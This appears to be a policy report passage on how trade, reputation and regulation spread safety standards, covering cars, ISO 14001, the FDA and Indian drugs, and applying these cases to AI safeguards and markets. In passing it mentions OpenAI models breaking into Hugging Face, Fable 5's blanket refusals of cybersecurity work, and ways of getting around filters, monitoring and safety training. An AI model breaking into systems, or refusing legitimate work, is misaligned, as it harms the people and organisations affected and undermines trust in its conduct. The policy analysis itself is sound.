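To find out whether trade was responsible, Perkins and Neumayer scored the rules of up to 147 developing countries from 0, for rules weaker than the EU's first modern standard, to 4, for rules that matched its fourth. They measured each country's exports of cars and parts, giving more weight to exports to countries with stricter rules. A country one standard deviation higher on this measure had 90% higher odds of having rules one step stricter, which would raise an even chance to about 66%. For investment by foreign carmakers, the odds were 45% higher.

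Countries differ in many ways that a comparison like this can miss, so Perkins and Neumayer also followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008. Exports to strict markets still predicted stricter rules in the following year. Foreign investment did not, but the investment data had so many gaps that this result is only weak evidence that investment has no effect.

Saikawa studied when 129 countries first adopted comprehensive standards between 1980 and 2000. The results imply that a country's odds of adopting them in a given year rose by about 56% if the share of its car exports going to countries with standards rose by 25 percentage points. Adoption was rare, so this would raise the chance from about 1% a year to about 1.6%. Countries were also more likely to adopt standards if their exporters had a weak position in foreign markets. Saikawa thinks these exporters wanted cleaner technology to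 set themselves apart from competitors, and then wanted a law requiring it at home so that using it would not put them at a disadvantage there. In China, interviews with car-industry managers, officials and researchers indicated that companies with the technology had lobbied for European standards. The government adopted them in 2000 despite strong opposition from other domestic carmakers.

Neither study can prove that exports caused the stricter rules. A government that wants a modern car industry might promote exports and tighten standards as part of the same plan. The evidence is better for the earlier step, in which companies change what they sell. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, studied a subsidy introduced by Japan in 2009 that gave buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 toward a car that beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Japanese carmakers sold some models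 in both Japan and the United States, and others in the United States but not in Japan. The subsidy gave them a reason to improve the fuel economy of only the first group, and before 2009 fuel economy had followed similar trends in the two groups.

The subsidy improved fuel economy by 25.2% in Japan and by about a third as much, 8.65%, in the affected models in the United States, which had not paid for it. Ito and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the resulting cut in carbon dioxide emissions took place in the United States, because Americans drive much more than the Japanese. The improvement spread mainly through cars that manufacturers built in one place and shipped to both countries.

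Fuel economy is a favorable case because drivers everywhere save money on fuel. Some other environmental standards have spread much less. In *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined the cost of reducing pollution in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. Most of that spending concerns how factories operate, and a state has little control over factories elsewhere, although it can keep out cars that don't meet its standards.

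Saikawa also examined whether adopting standards helped a country's car exports. The estimates imply that exports were about twice as large when both the exporting and importing countries had standards as when only the exporter did. Rich countries' exports fell as more countries adopted standards, so any advantage the early adopters had did not last.

Among lower-middle-income countries, those with standards exported more even to countries without them, so market access cannot explain the difference. Saikawa suggests that the standards signaled that a country could make technically advanced cars, which would improve its national reputation. But the estimate implies that exports rose more than tenfold, which is hard to believe. These countries' car industries were probably improving in other ways at the same time.

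### When customers impose the standard

Under World Trade Organization rules, a government can ban imports that fail its product standards, but it has much less freedom to ban goods because of how they were made. Companies, however, can be as strict as they like with their suppliers. Berliner and Prakash report in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* that General Motors, Ford and BMW require their overseas suppliers to have ISO 14001 certificates. To get one, a company must set up and document a system for managing its effects on the environment, and accept regular audits by an accredited outsider. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries were certified.

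Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to get ISO 14001 certification if their country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. Using data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, Berliner and Prakash later found that pressure from export customers and foreign investors led companies to get certified only if their home country had poor regulation, which they measured by its level of corruption.

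Berliner and Prakash attribute this to national reputation. In a country whose officials take bribes, distant customers suspect even a clean factory of polluting, and a certificate from an outside auditor helps it distinguish itself from polluting ones. A factory in a well-governed country gains less from a certificate because customers already trust its regulators.

This offers some support for the idea that one country's good reputation can push companies elsewhere to improve. If customers trusted American AI and distrusted Chinese AI, a Chinese developer selling to foreign banks would have more reason than an American one to pay for an outside audit. But it would do so to escape its country's reputation, and less careful Chinese developers could continue without improving.

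An audit is also only as useful as the changes it leads to. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, Potoski and Prakash (2014) report that whether ISO 14001 reduces pollution depends on how strict a country's own rules are. Perkins and Neumayer cite growing evidence that voluntary environmental codes typically do little to improve companies' environmental performance. Counting certificates can therefore overstate how far standards have spread.

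### Why companies sell separate versions

Strict standards stop spreading when companies sell a safer product where rules are strict and a less safe one elsewhere. Global NCAP, which supports crash-testing programs around the world, demonstrated this by crashing the cheapest new Hyundai sedan available in the United States, an Accent, into the cheapest one available in Mexico, a Grand i10. The Accent had six airbags and electronic stability control, and it protected its driver well. The Grand i10 had two airbags and an unstable structure, and its driver would probably have suffered life-threatening injuries. It would have earned zero stars in the Latin American ratings, according to the FIA Foundation's *Global NCAP car-to-car test demonstrates global vehicle safety double standard*.

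Mexico exports many cars to the United States, so by Vogel's reasoning its carmakers should have wanted American standards at home. David Ward, a road-safety campaigner quoted by the FIA Foundation, accuses the Mexican carmakers' association of "relentless lobbying" to delay even the United Nations' minimum standards. Ward is not neutral, but carmakers would have had a reason to lobby for delay. Consumers International's 2016 *Safer Cars for Latin America Campaign Report* describes how a factory in Mexico could build one car to the highest safety standards for the United States or Europe and another without those safety features for Latin America. If every large maker can build both cheaply, a stricter law raises all their costs and gives none of them an advantage.

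A company's choice between one version and two comes down to cost. Let *N* be the number of cars it sells each year where rules are weak. The safer version costs *c* more per car to make, and buyers there will pay *b* more for it. Keeping a separate version costs *F* a year in extra design and production. The company sells the safer car everywhere if:

*N* × (*c* − *b*) < *F*

Global NCAP estimated that a typical small car could pass the UN's frontal crash test with a second airbag and a stronger body, which together cost about $200 per car. Suppose a maker sells 300,000 cars a year in countries with weak rules, and making a separate version for them adds $30 million a year to its costs. If buyers there pay nothing extra for safety, selling them the safer car instead would add $60 million, so the maker keeps two versions. If it sold only 100,000 cars there, the safer car would add $20 million,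 and one version would be cheaper.

Reputation can lead a company to sell only the strict version by raising *b*. With 300,000 cars, the maker switches to a single version once buyers will pay more than $100 extra for safety, even though $100 covers only half the cost of that safety. Buyers therefore do not have to pay the full cost of safety for a strict standard to spread, as long as separate versions are expensive. A company can also damage its name by selling a worse product in poorer countries, which adds to *F*. Bradford notes that a single standard makes it easier to keep one global brand.

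### What made carmakers change

Publicity from crash tests seems to have led Volkswagen to make its cars in India safer. A version of the Polo without airbags earned zero stars in Global NCAP's tests of Indian cars. Volkswagen agreed in 2014 to make two front airbags standard in India, and the Polo with airbags earned four stars, according to IIHS's *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short* (2014). The popular Datsun Go and Suzuki Swift earned zero stars later that year.

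The Polo was easy to improve because its body was already sound. Ward, then Global NCAP's secretary-general, said the Datsun Go's structure was so weak that fitting an airbag would be pointless, and the organization asked Nissan, which makes Datsuns, to withdraw the car and redesign it. Nissan knew how to build safe cars, as several of its American models won IIHS safety awards the same year, but it had not applied that knowledge to the car it sold to Indian drivers.

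Legal requirements seem to have worked in Brazil. Consumers International looked at 22 models that had earned zero or one star in Latin American crash tests, all but one of them without airbags. In 2016 carmakers still sold some of the versions without airbags in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Peru, but none in Brazil, which required airbags and had its own frontal crash test. Brazil's standards were still weaker than the UN's. The comparison covers only five countries, but carmakers were evidently able to add airbags when the law required them.

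A local law may still allow an outdated design. Global NCAP's *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates 'zero star' double standard* compares two new Peugeots, one from Argentina and one from Chile. The Argentine car complied with local rules and had two airbags and stability control, but Peugeot had developed it in the late 1990s, its structure was unstable, and it would have earned zero stars. A rule that requires specific equipment is easier to check than one that requires a good crash-test result, but it guarantees less protection.

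### Which AI safeguards travel with the model

Like carmakers, AI developers can build some safety measures into the product and add others afterwards. A model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Safeguards in the weights are present in every copy of the model, but the developer chooses which customers get the safeguards that run alongside it on the developer's computers.

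| Safeguard | Can the developer vary it by country, customer or product? |
|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Only by training another model |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes, with further training and testing |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, at little cost |
| Monitoring how customers use the model | Yes, at little cost |
| Publishing a safety report | No, once it is public |
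| Keeping the weights private | No |

The formula for cars also applies here, although the main cost of a safeguard is often lost sales to customers who find the model less useful. Suppose a strict country requires a safeguard that would cost a developer $20 million a year in lost sales if used everywhere. If a separate version for other countries would need $50 million a year of extra training and testing, the developer will sell the safer model to everyone. If it can switch off a filter elsewhere for $1 million, it will probably do that instead. Strict standards may therefore fail to spread when a safeguard is cheap to switch off, even though software is cheap to copy. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expects the EU's AI law to spread less widely than its privacy law and lists such product differentiation as a possible obstacle.

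Measures that developers take early in training are the most likely to spread to other markets. If a developer excludes weapon-making instructions from the training data, it would have to repeat much of the training to sell a model that had learned from them. Developers usually train models to refuse certain requests at a later stage, so they can finish the same partly trained model in two ways, one for the public and one for, say, a defense ministry. That costs less than training a new model, but the developer still has to test and update both versions.

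Filters are separate programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers. A developer can set them differently for each customer, sometimes for good reasons. A security company may need help with attack code that the developer would refuse to a stranger, and Fable 5's blanket refusals on cybersecurity annoyed such customers. But this flexibility also lets a developer apply a filter only in countries that require it. Like the Polo's airbags, a filter adds most to a model that is already sound. If a law requires only a filter, the model behind it could still be badly trained, and users who got past the filter would reach that model.

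Selling different versions in different countries is more dangerous in AI than in cars. The airbags in an American's Hyundai protect her just as well whatever Hyundai sells in Mexico. But if an AI developer filters requests for help with cyberattacks only in Europe, an attacker can use the unfiltered service from another country against a European hospital. A strict country therefore needs the filter to apply everywhere. It could make that a condition of selling to its own customers, but its regulators would then have to check the developer's service abroad.

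Monitoring has the same weakness. A developer can search its records for signs of misuse, such as many accounts working on parts of one attack, but privacy laws differ between countries and some business customers do not want the developer to keep their data. Attackers could split their work between monitored and unmonitored accounts.

Disclosure crosses borders more easily. When Tencent published its safety report on Hy4, a buyer in Brazil could read it as easily as one in China. If one large market required such reports from every developer that sold there, buyers everywhere could use them. This would work only if developers published the reports, rather than just giving them to a regulator in confidence, and sold the same version elsewhere. Even a public report does not make a model safer unless someone acts on it.

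Whether a developer can apply a rule to only some of its customers also depends on the systems it has built. The US order that led to the Fable 5 shutdown took effect worldwide only because Anthropic had no way to apply it more narrowly. A developer that expects more such orders has a good reason to start checking its users' identities, and the next rule might then have no effect outside the country that issued it.

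A standard for products on the market would not cover dangerous models that are unreleased, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. A government could also require all developers that sell in its country to secure and monitor their internal systems. Like ISO 14001, that rule would cover how a company works, and regulators would need access to the company to check whether it complied.

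A developer loses most of its control over a model once people can download the weights. The download doesn't include filters and monitoring that run on the developer's computers. It does include the effects of safety training, but someone with the right skills can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, usually for a small fraction of what it cost to build. The developer cannot recall the copies or limit them to one country. If strict standards in one market lead a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private, they therefore protect people everywhere, but only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, regulators in the strict market can require companies that offer the model there to add filters, but people who run their own copies can leave them out.

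## How a trusted drug regulator affects exporters

Few patients can judge a medicine, even after taking it. Someone who recovers might have recovered anyway, and someone who stays ill may have had a weak drug or a disease that is hard to treat. Medicines are therefore largely credence goods, and patients and doctors depend on a regulator, the best known being the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to judge for them. When the FDA approves a drug, the company that makes it benefits from the agency's reputation, whether the company is American or Indian.

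### How the FDA built its reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter traces the FDA's influence to what companies, doctors, politicians and the public believe about it. No company may sell a prescription drug in the United States until the FDA declares it safe and effective for its intended use. Most regulators can act only once a product is on sale, by fining its maker or seizing stock. Carpenter argues that the power to refuse a product beforehand gives the FDA much more influence than its resources suggest. Much of this influence is hard to observe. For example, Carpenter says in a *Pharmaceutical Executive* interview, "Science and Politics at the FDA" (2010), that companies abandon promising drugs partway through testing because they expect the FDA to reject them.

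Congress gave the agency these powers after two drug disasters. In 1937 an untested medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide later caused a wave of severe birth defects in other countries, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve it. In July 1962 the Washington Post told Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a law that also required proof that drugs work.

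A Senate subcommittee leaked the thalidomide story when it did to rescue a failing reform bill, according to a former FDA official who reviewed Carpenter's book for the magazine Asterisk. Still, the agency had a real success to advertise. A prevented disaster is usually invisible, but thalidomide was on sale across Western Europe, so Americans could see what Kelsey's refusal had spared them.

The FDA used its new powers to decide what counts as evidence. It set out the phases of clinical trials and made randomized trials routine. These trials assign patients by chance to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so any difference in health between the two groups is probably due to the drug. Other countries copied both the agency and its methods.

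### Reputation or market size

Carpenter gives two reasons for the FDA's influence abroad. The United States is by far the largest drug market, so companies everywhere design their research to satisfy the FDA. Regulators in dozens of countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Japan, also model themselves on the agency. The first reason is market size, as in Bradford's account, and it would hold even if nobody admired the FDA. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the power the FDA gets from market size would shrink as other markets grew.

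Europe's recent experience helps separate the two. Its regulators are as well regarded as the FDA, but Fick (2026), in *European health chief says EU is at ‘a critical point’*, reports that drug launches there fell by more than a third after May 2025, when President Trump introduced a policy linking American drug prices to the lower prices paid in other rich countries. Companies now fear that a low price in Europe will cost them money in the United States, which a consultant quoted by Fick calls the industry's main source of profit.

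The slowdown began before that policy. *Is Europe Becoming a Later Regulatory Launch Market?* (2026) estimates that medicines the FDA approved between 2014 and 2018 had a 64.8% chance of gaining European authorization within two years, compared with 46.2% for those approved between 2019 and 2023. The study cannot establish why, but a good regulator is evidently not enough to attract companies to a market that pays them less.

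Singapore has only about six million people, so few drug companies depend on selling there. Yet in October 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) recognized its regulator as one that other regulators can rely on, seven months before it recognized the FDA. A country can therefore gain a reputation for competent regulation without a large market.

### What an exporter saves

The WHO keeps a list of regulators that have passed its evaluation. In May 2024 it added the FDA and the European network of regulators from 30 countries, according to WHO's *Largest number of regulatory agencies for medical products approved* (2024). By August 2025 the list had 39 agencies. A regulator without the staff to review every drug or inspect every factory can use the listed agencies' work as a reference, according to EMA's *European medicines network designated as WHO listed authority*, but it still makes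 the final decision.

Well-staffed regulators also rely on one another. The EU and the United States have recognized each other's factory inspections since 2017, though European regulators mostly used the FDA's inspections of American plants. Since October 2025 they can also use its inspections of plants in other countries, according to GaBI's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026). They decide case by case, and the company has to supply the inspection report. So an Indian factory that has satisfied the FDA may avoid a second inspection before selling to Europe.

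Suppose an inspection costs a factory $50,000 in staff time and lost production, and a company wants to sell in ten countries. Ten inspections would cost $500,000. If the other nine countries accepted the first country's report, and each required $5,000 of paperwork, the total would be $95,000. For a company that exports a million packs a year, the cost would fall from 50 cents a pack to about 10. A company that exports 100 million packs would save less than half a cent a pack, so relying on another country's inspections helps small exporters most.

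Approval can also bring good newcomers into the market. In the earlier example of national reputations, a company of quality 120 stayed out because it would lose 30 on its first sale. If a trusted regulator approved only products of quality 100 or more, buyers would pay at least 100. The company would then lose at most 10 at first and could expect to earn about 23 later, so it would export. But companies outside the regulator's country can benefit too, since a Swiss or Indian company can get FDA approval on the same terms as an American one.

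### Whether strict approval helped drug industries

Matheny credited government standards with making American drug companies market leaders. Critics have long argued that strict approval held those companies back. After 1962, new drugs often reached Europeans before Americans, a delay known as the "drug lag". Trials became so expensive that some drugs were not worth developing. Companies also had to guess what the FDA wanted. In 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech ran a study without asking whether the FDA would accept its measure of success, and was shocked when the agency rejected the product. The reviewer in Asterisk accepts most of these complaints, with qualifications.

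The same reviewer argues that the modern FDA has largely fixed these problems. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund the reviews, and the agency's staff more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. It now tells companies in advance what evidence it expects, and in recent years it has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator. But the fees also make the agency look dependent on the companies it judges.

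China offers the best evidence that strict approval can help an industry. In 2015 it began making its drug reviews faster and more rigorous, largely by copying the FDA. Chinese drugs' share of the world's drug licensing deals has since grown from almost zero to 26%, according to a Bloomberg report that the reviewer cites. However, the reforms changed speed and rigor together, so the growth cannot be credited to rigor alone. Western companies that license Chinese drugs also want trial results that the FDA will accept, because they hope to sell in the United States. So some of the influence that seems to come from the FDA's reputation again comes from access to the American market.

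Matheny's claim about medicines is therefore plausible but unproven. American drug companies had strict standards, but they also had the world's largest home market, where they could charge high prices. Carpenter hypothesizes that testing made the market more trustworthy. The complaints about Genentech's era suggest that an industry can tolerate a demanding regulator more easily than a slow or unpredictable one.

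### Indian drugs in Africa and elsewhere

A medicine's country of origin is a poor guide to its quality if companies send better products to some countries than to others. India supplies much of the world's cheap medicine, and experts long suspected some of its manufacturers of sending their worst products to countries with weak regulators. One large manufacturer, Ranbaxy, pleaded guilty in 2013 to US criminal charges over adulterated drugs and fabricated data. The whistleblower in the case said that the company broke the rules most where it was least likely to be caught.

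Bate, Jin and colleagues tested this suspicion in *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade* (working paper 2014, journal version 2016). Between 2009 and 2012 they sent local people into pharmacies to ask for four common drugs, two of them for tuberculosis. The shoppers had no prescription and bought whatever brand the pharmacist suggested. Of the samples, 1,470 were labelled as made in India. A sample failed if it contained less than 80% of the active ingredient it should have had. Overall, 10.9% failed: 7% contained too little and 3.9% contained none.

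| Where the shoppers bought the drug | Samples | Too little active ingredient | No active ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 956 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| African countries | 430 | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| Brazil, China, Russia, Thailand and Turkey | 84 | 0% | 4.8% |

Bate and colleagues found that drugs sold in Africa failed more often than those sold elsewhere, even among samples of the same drug with the same manufacturer's name on the label. They compared samples this way in case the African drugs were worse because different companies supplied them.

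The difference lay mainly in unregistered drugs, which had not been authorized by the government of the country where they were sold. Between 92% and 94% of registered drugs passed in each of the three groups of countries, while 68% of unregistered drugs passed in India and fewer than half in Africa. Registration costs money that a company cannot recover if it loses its customers, so a company that registers its drugs has more reason to maintain their quality, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

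Bate and colleagues considered other explanations for the weak drugs. Heat can spoil drugs in storage, but the Indian cities were hotter than the African ones. Counterfeiters could have copied the labels, but they have little reason to include any active ingredient, since the penalty is usually the same with or without it. All eight samples that companies or officials confirmed as Chinese counterfeits contained none. Bate and colleagues conclude that the weak drugs probably came from the Indian manufacturers on the labels or from their exporters, who were in effect selling separate versions in different countries, as carmakers did in Mexico and the United States.

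The study cannot prove this. The shoppers bought the drugs at the end of the supply chain, so a manufacturer, an exporter or a local distributor could have been responsible for a bad one. The argument about counterfeiters is inferred from their incentives, and nobody traced the weak samples to a factory. The study also cannot show that registration itself improved quality, because careful companies may be more likely to register. The gap between Africa and India was no longer statistically significant once Bate and colleagues accounted for income and other differences between countries. They also had too few samples from any other exporting country to say whether Indian drugs were worse than the rest. But the test was basic and the shoppers avoided street vendors, so the true failure rate was probably higher.

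Weak antibiotics also harm people who never took them. A dose too small to kill all the bacteria can leave the resistant ones to multiply, and resistant infections spread, including to countries where the medicines are good.

### When a whole country pays

Governments that buy from a careless country can pressure its government. Nigeria and Ghana banned some Indian drug companies, and an Indian minister once went to Nigeria and named companies it should boycott. Bate and colleagues suggest going further and copying aviation regulators. In 2014 the United States downgraded India's aviation safety rating, which stopped every Indian airline, however safe, from expanding its flights to the United States. The United States restored the rating in 2015. Such a penalty is unfair to careful companies, but it gives the government an urgent reason to supervise the careless ones, even if customers don't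 notice any problem.

India's response to a series of poisonings shows both the effect and the limits of such pressure. In 2022 the WHO linked Indian cough syrups to the deaths of about 70 children in the Gambia, and officials in Uzbekistan blamed another Indian company's syrup for deaths there. The syrups contained toxic industrial solvents, one of which had also been in the American elixir of 1937. India at first disputed the finding about the Gambia, saying it had tested the company's samples and found no contamination. But from June 2023 it required exporters to have cough syrup tested at an approved laboratory before shipping it, and it later tightened its rules for drug factories, giving small companies longer to comply.

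India's export test did not cover syrup made for the home market. In 2025, more than 20 children in central India died after taking a contaminated domestic syrup. India had acted first on exports, where its reputation with foreign buyers was at stake, as the US Congress had with its meat inspections of 1891. A government that raises standards to protect exports may leave its own citizens less protected than foreign buyers.

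### How fast the FDA's reputation is eroding

The FDA lost several thousand employees in the government's staff cuts of 2025 and the departures that followed. Its drug center alone had a net loss of 1,093 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Eglovitch's *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (2025). The agency's leaders also kept changing. Richard Pazdur, the fourth person to run the drug center that year, left after three weeks, according to Axios' *FDA reaches "tipping point" after high-level departures* (2025). The head of the FDA resigned in 2026. On November 30, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the post, the health secretary named another temporary head, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026).

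In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share of Americans confident that the FDA gives trustworthy health information fell from 73% in September 2024 to 59% in August 2026, and the share who were very confident fell from 23% to 11%. Nearly all of the fall came in 2025. The question was about public health information, so the answers may reflect arguments over vaccines more than doubts about new drugs. Public confidence had also fallen in the early 2000s, after the agency was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks. In 2000, 61% of Americans thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective, but by 2006, 36% did.

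Drug companies worry mostly about whether they can predict the FDA's decisions. In an industry survey by BioCentury (2025), the most common concern was "inconsistency". Respondents praised the agency's staff but thought its leaders were following a political agenda. Fierce Biotech's *Biotech leaders urge Senate to restore FDA's key functions* reports that one California company began working with the European regulator to enroll patients outside the United States. Few companies can avoid the FDA altogether, because they need American customers, so the agency can keep most of its power over companies even if it loses much of its reputation with them.

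The FDA's reviewers have mostly kept to their deadlines. Of the 53 new drugs the agency approved in 2025, only two took more than 12 months to review, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Staff cuts have done more damage to work that outsiders rarely see. In *Federal Service* (November 2026), Califf, a former head of the agency, says that companies can no longer get advice from many of its most experienced experts, and that the cuts have depleted the teams that inspect factories and watch for problems with drugs already on sale.

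Foreign regulators have been slower to react than the American public. The head of the European Medicines Agency told Reuters in April 2026 that ties with the FDA remained strong, although Europe was quietly attracting some American scientists. European regulators began to rely on more of the FDA's foreign inspections in October 2025, after the first large cuts. They had tested the arrangement in a pilot program announced in 2023, so their confidence came from work the FDA did when it had more inspectors.

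In Zhong's formula, a long record makes a reputation slow to change. The FDA's record with other regulators goes back decades, which protects its reputation from a brief crisis. But an agency with a long record can also do worse work for years before the regulators who rely on it find out, and exporters can keep using its approval after it has become less reliable.

### What AI lacks

Reputation was only one of the things that made medicines safe. A drug company has to test its products before it can sell them, whatever its reputation. A doctor usually chooses the drug for the patient. Courts can also punish a company for harm that the regulator failed to prevent. Merck, for example, agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over Vioxx, which the FDA had approved. AI developers face much less of this pressure.

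| | Prescription drugs in the United States | Advanced AI models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker needs the FDA's approval | The developer decides, and federal testing is voluntary |
| Evidence | Published requirements and agreed trial methods | No agreed standard for what is safe enough |
| Choice of product | Usually made by a doctor | Often made by the user or a manager |
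| Harm after sale | Long-established lawsuits and criminal penalties | Courts have little precedent to follow |

No US federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* noted on December 4, 2026, when it proposed such a law. The EU's AI law requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, but not to wait for a regulator's approval. The US government's AI testing center has a $15 million budget, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing (*Check Before Launch*, 2026).

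The FDA's requirements are public, so a regulator in Ghana can find out what an American approval means before relying on it. But the White House has chosen not to publish its framework for vetting AI models (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A foreign hospital or government therefore cannot tell what a model had to do to pass, so American developers gain little abroad from passing.

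Shibu (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favors considering one, but lists groundwork that governments should do first. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the idea, warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike, a particular danger for a product that people use to express themselves. The complaints about political decisions at the FDA give this objection some force. However, the agency's career reviewers kept meeting their deadlines despite turnover among its leaders, which suggests that relying on career reviewers could partly address the problem.

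An AI regulator would find it harder than the FDA did to prove its worth. Americans could see that thalidomide harmed far fewer babies in the US than in Europe because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had withheld approval. But attackers can use an AI model against a country that refused to approve it, so a careful country might suffer as much damage as a careless one, and its regulator would have no comparable success to show the public.

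Without approval, liability or expert buyers, a national reputation for safe AI would have to provide most of the incentive to keep standards high on its own. The closest parallel in medicines is the unregistered drugs that customers in African pharmacies bought on the pharmacist's suggestion. Their labels named the same country and often the same company as those of registered drugs, but more than half of them failed testing.

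## Whether buyers pay for safer AI

Most buyers of AI have no expert to choose for them, whereas a doctor usually chooses a patient's drugs. Buyers range from teenagers picking a chatbot to defense ministries, and they differ in what they can find out about a model and how much they suffer if it fails.

| Buyer | What it can observe | Harms it bears |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Rude, useless or obviously wrong answers | Bad advice, leaked personal data |
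| Businesses | Errors in their own tests, customers' complaints, outages | Lost customers, lawsuits, leaked company data |
| Governments | The same, plus their own security tests | Spying, loss of supply, attacks on the public |

Among buyers, only governments have much reason to care about harm to strangers, because the strangers may be their own citizens. But an official buying software for an office may think no more about cyberattacks on hospitals than someone buying it for a bank would.

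### How accident costs reach the developer

A business can have good reason to pay for a safer model even if its own customers have never heard of the developer. Nikita Tsoy works out the incentives in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One developer sells its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost and the developer does not. Events happen in this order:

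1. The developer decides how much safety work to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each agency.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add, for example by training the chatbot further on its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travelers.

In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, an agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*S*, where *S* is the total safety work behind its chatbot, *b* reflects how much accidents cost the agency, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained chatbot. Doubling the safety work therefore halves the avoidable part of the cost. An agency adds safety work until any more would cost more than it saves. If the developer has already done some of that work, the agency does that much less and saves money, and the developer can ask for part of the saving in its fee.

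Suppose a developer could do safety work that saves each of five agencies $2 million, or $10 million in all. If the developer and the agencies have equal bargaining power, a flat fee gives the developer half of the saving, or $5 million. The developer won't do the work if the cost is $6 million, even though it and the agencies together would gain $4 million. A developer that charges by use gets an even smaller share, because a usage fee raises an agency's cost for every sale and the agency resists it more. With ten agencies instead of five, a flat fee would bring the developer $10 million for the same work.

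But the agencies may spend more on safety than is good for their joint profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from the others, but those customers add nothing to the agencies' combined sales. If five agencies offer fairly similar services, Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to all five together. Each then aims for about 50% more safety work than would maximize their joint profit.

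This theory supports a safety premium without requiring travelers to know anything about AI. But it covers only accidents that cost the agencies money and leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that safety work never makes a chatbot less useful, which customers annoyed by Fable 5's refusals would dispute. When Tsoy adds rival developers, competition lowers their fees but doesn't increase their safety work, because the amount of safety work depends on how much accidents cost the customers. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that one safe developer will make its rivals safer.

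### How a weak rule can backfire

Regulators could require the safety work that developers leave undone, but a rule aimed only at application companies can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and an application company that agree on how to split their revenue before either does any safety work.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose each point of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding *s* points costs *s*²/100 units.

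| Rule | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Application must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Model must reach 50 and application 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Without a rule, each company stops at 25 points, for a total of 50, because another point would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. A rule that the application must reach 40 lowers the total to 40. The developer knows that the application company has to meet the requirement with or without its help, so it does nothing and still collects half the revenue. The application company complies because it still makes a small profit. With these numbers, any requirement between 37.5 and 50 makes the product less safe.

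Stricter rules for both companies make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Each company would be willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rules give it that assurance. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy found no backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Tsoy's theory, the developer negotiates its fee after doing the safety work, so a rule requiring safer chatbots makes that work more valuable to the agencies and lets the developer charge more for it. In Laufer and colleagues' theory, the developer agrees to its share before doing that work. AI developers usually set prices for models they have already built, which is closer to Tsoy's theory, but a long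 contract signed before the next model exists is closer to Laufer and colleagues'.

### What people say they would pay for

Most research on demand for safer AI measures stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose or pay. They may behave differently when they spend their own money.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a choice experiment to compare how much 11 ethical principles appealed to 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest, above preventing harm, which includes safety and security. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group ethically disengaged and think its members leave such matters to regulators.

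In a US experiment with 1,989 people, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, found that making an AI service free sharply increased interest in it. Privacy also affected demand. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) could bid for a label that protected them from data leaks. On average they bid close to what the protection was worth, though those who chose personalized AI bid more. This is encouraging for developers that invest in data security, but the label guaranteed that no leak would happen, which no real certificate can do.

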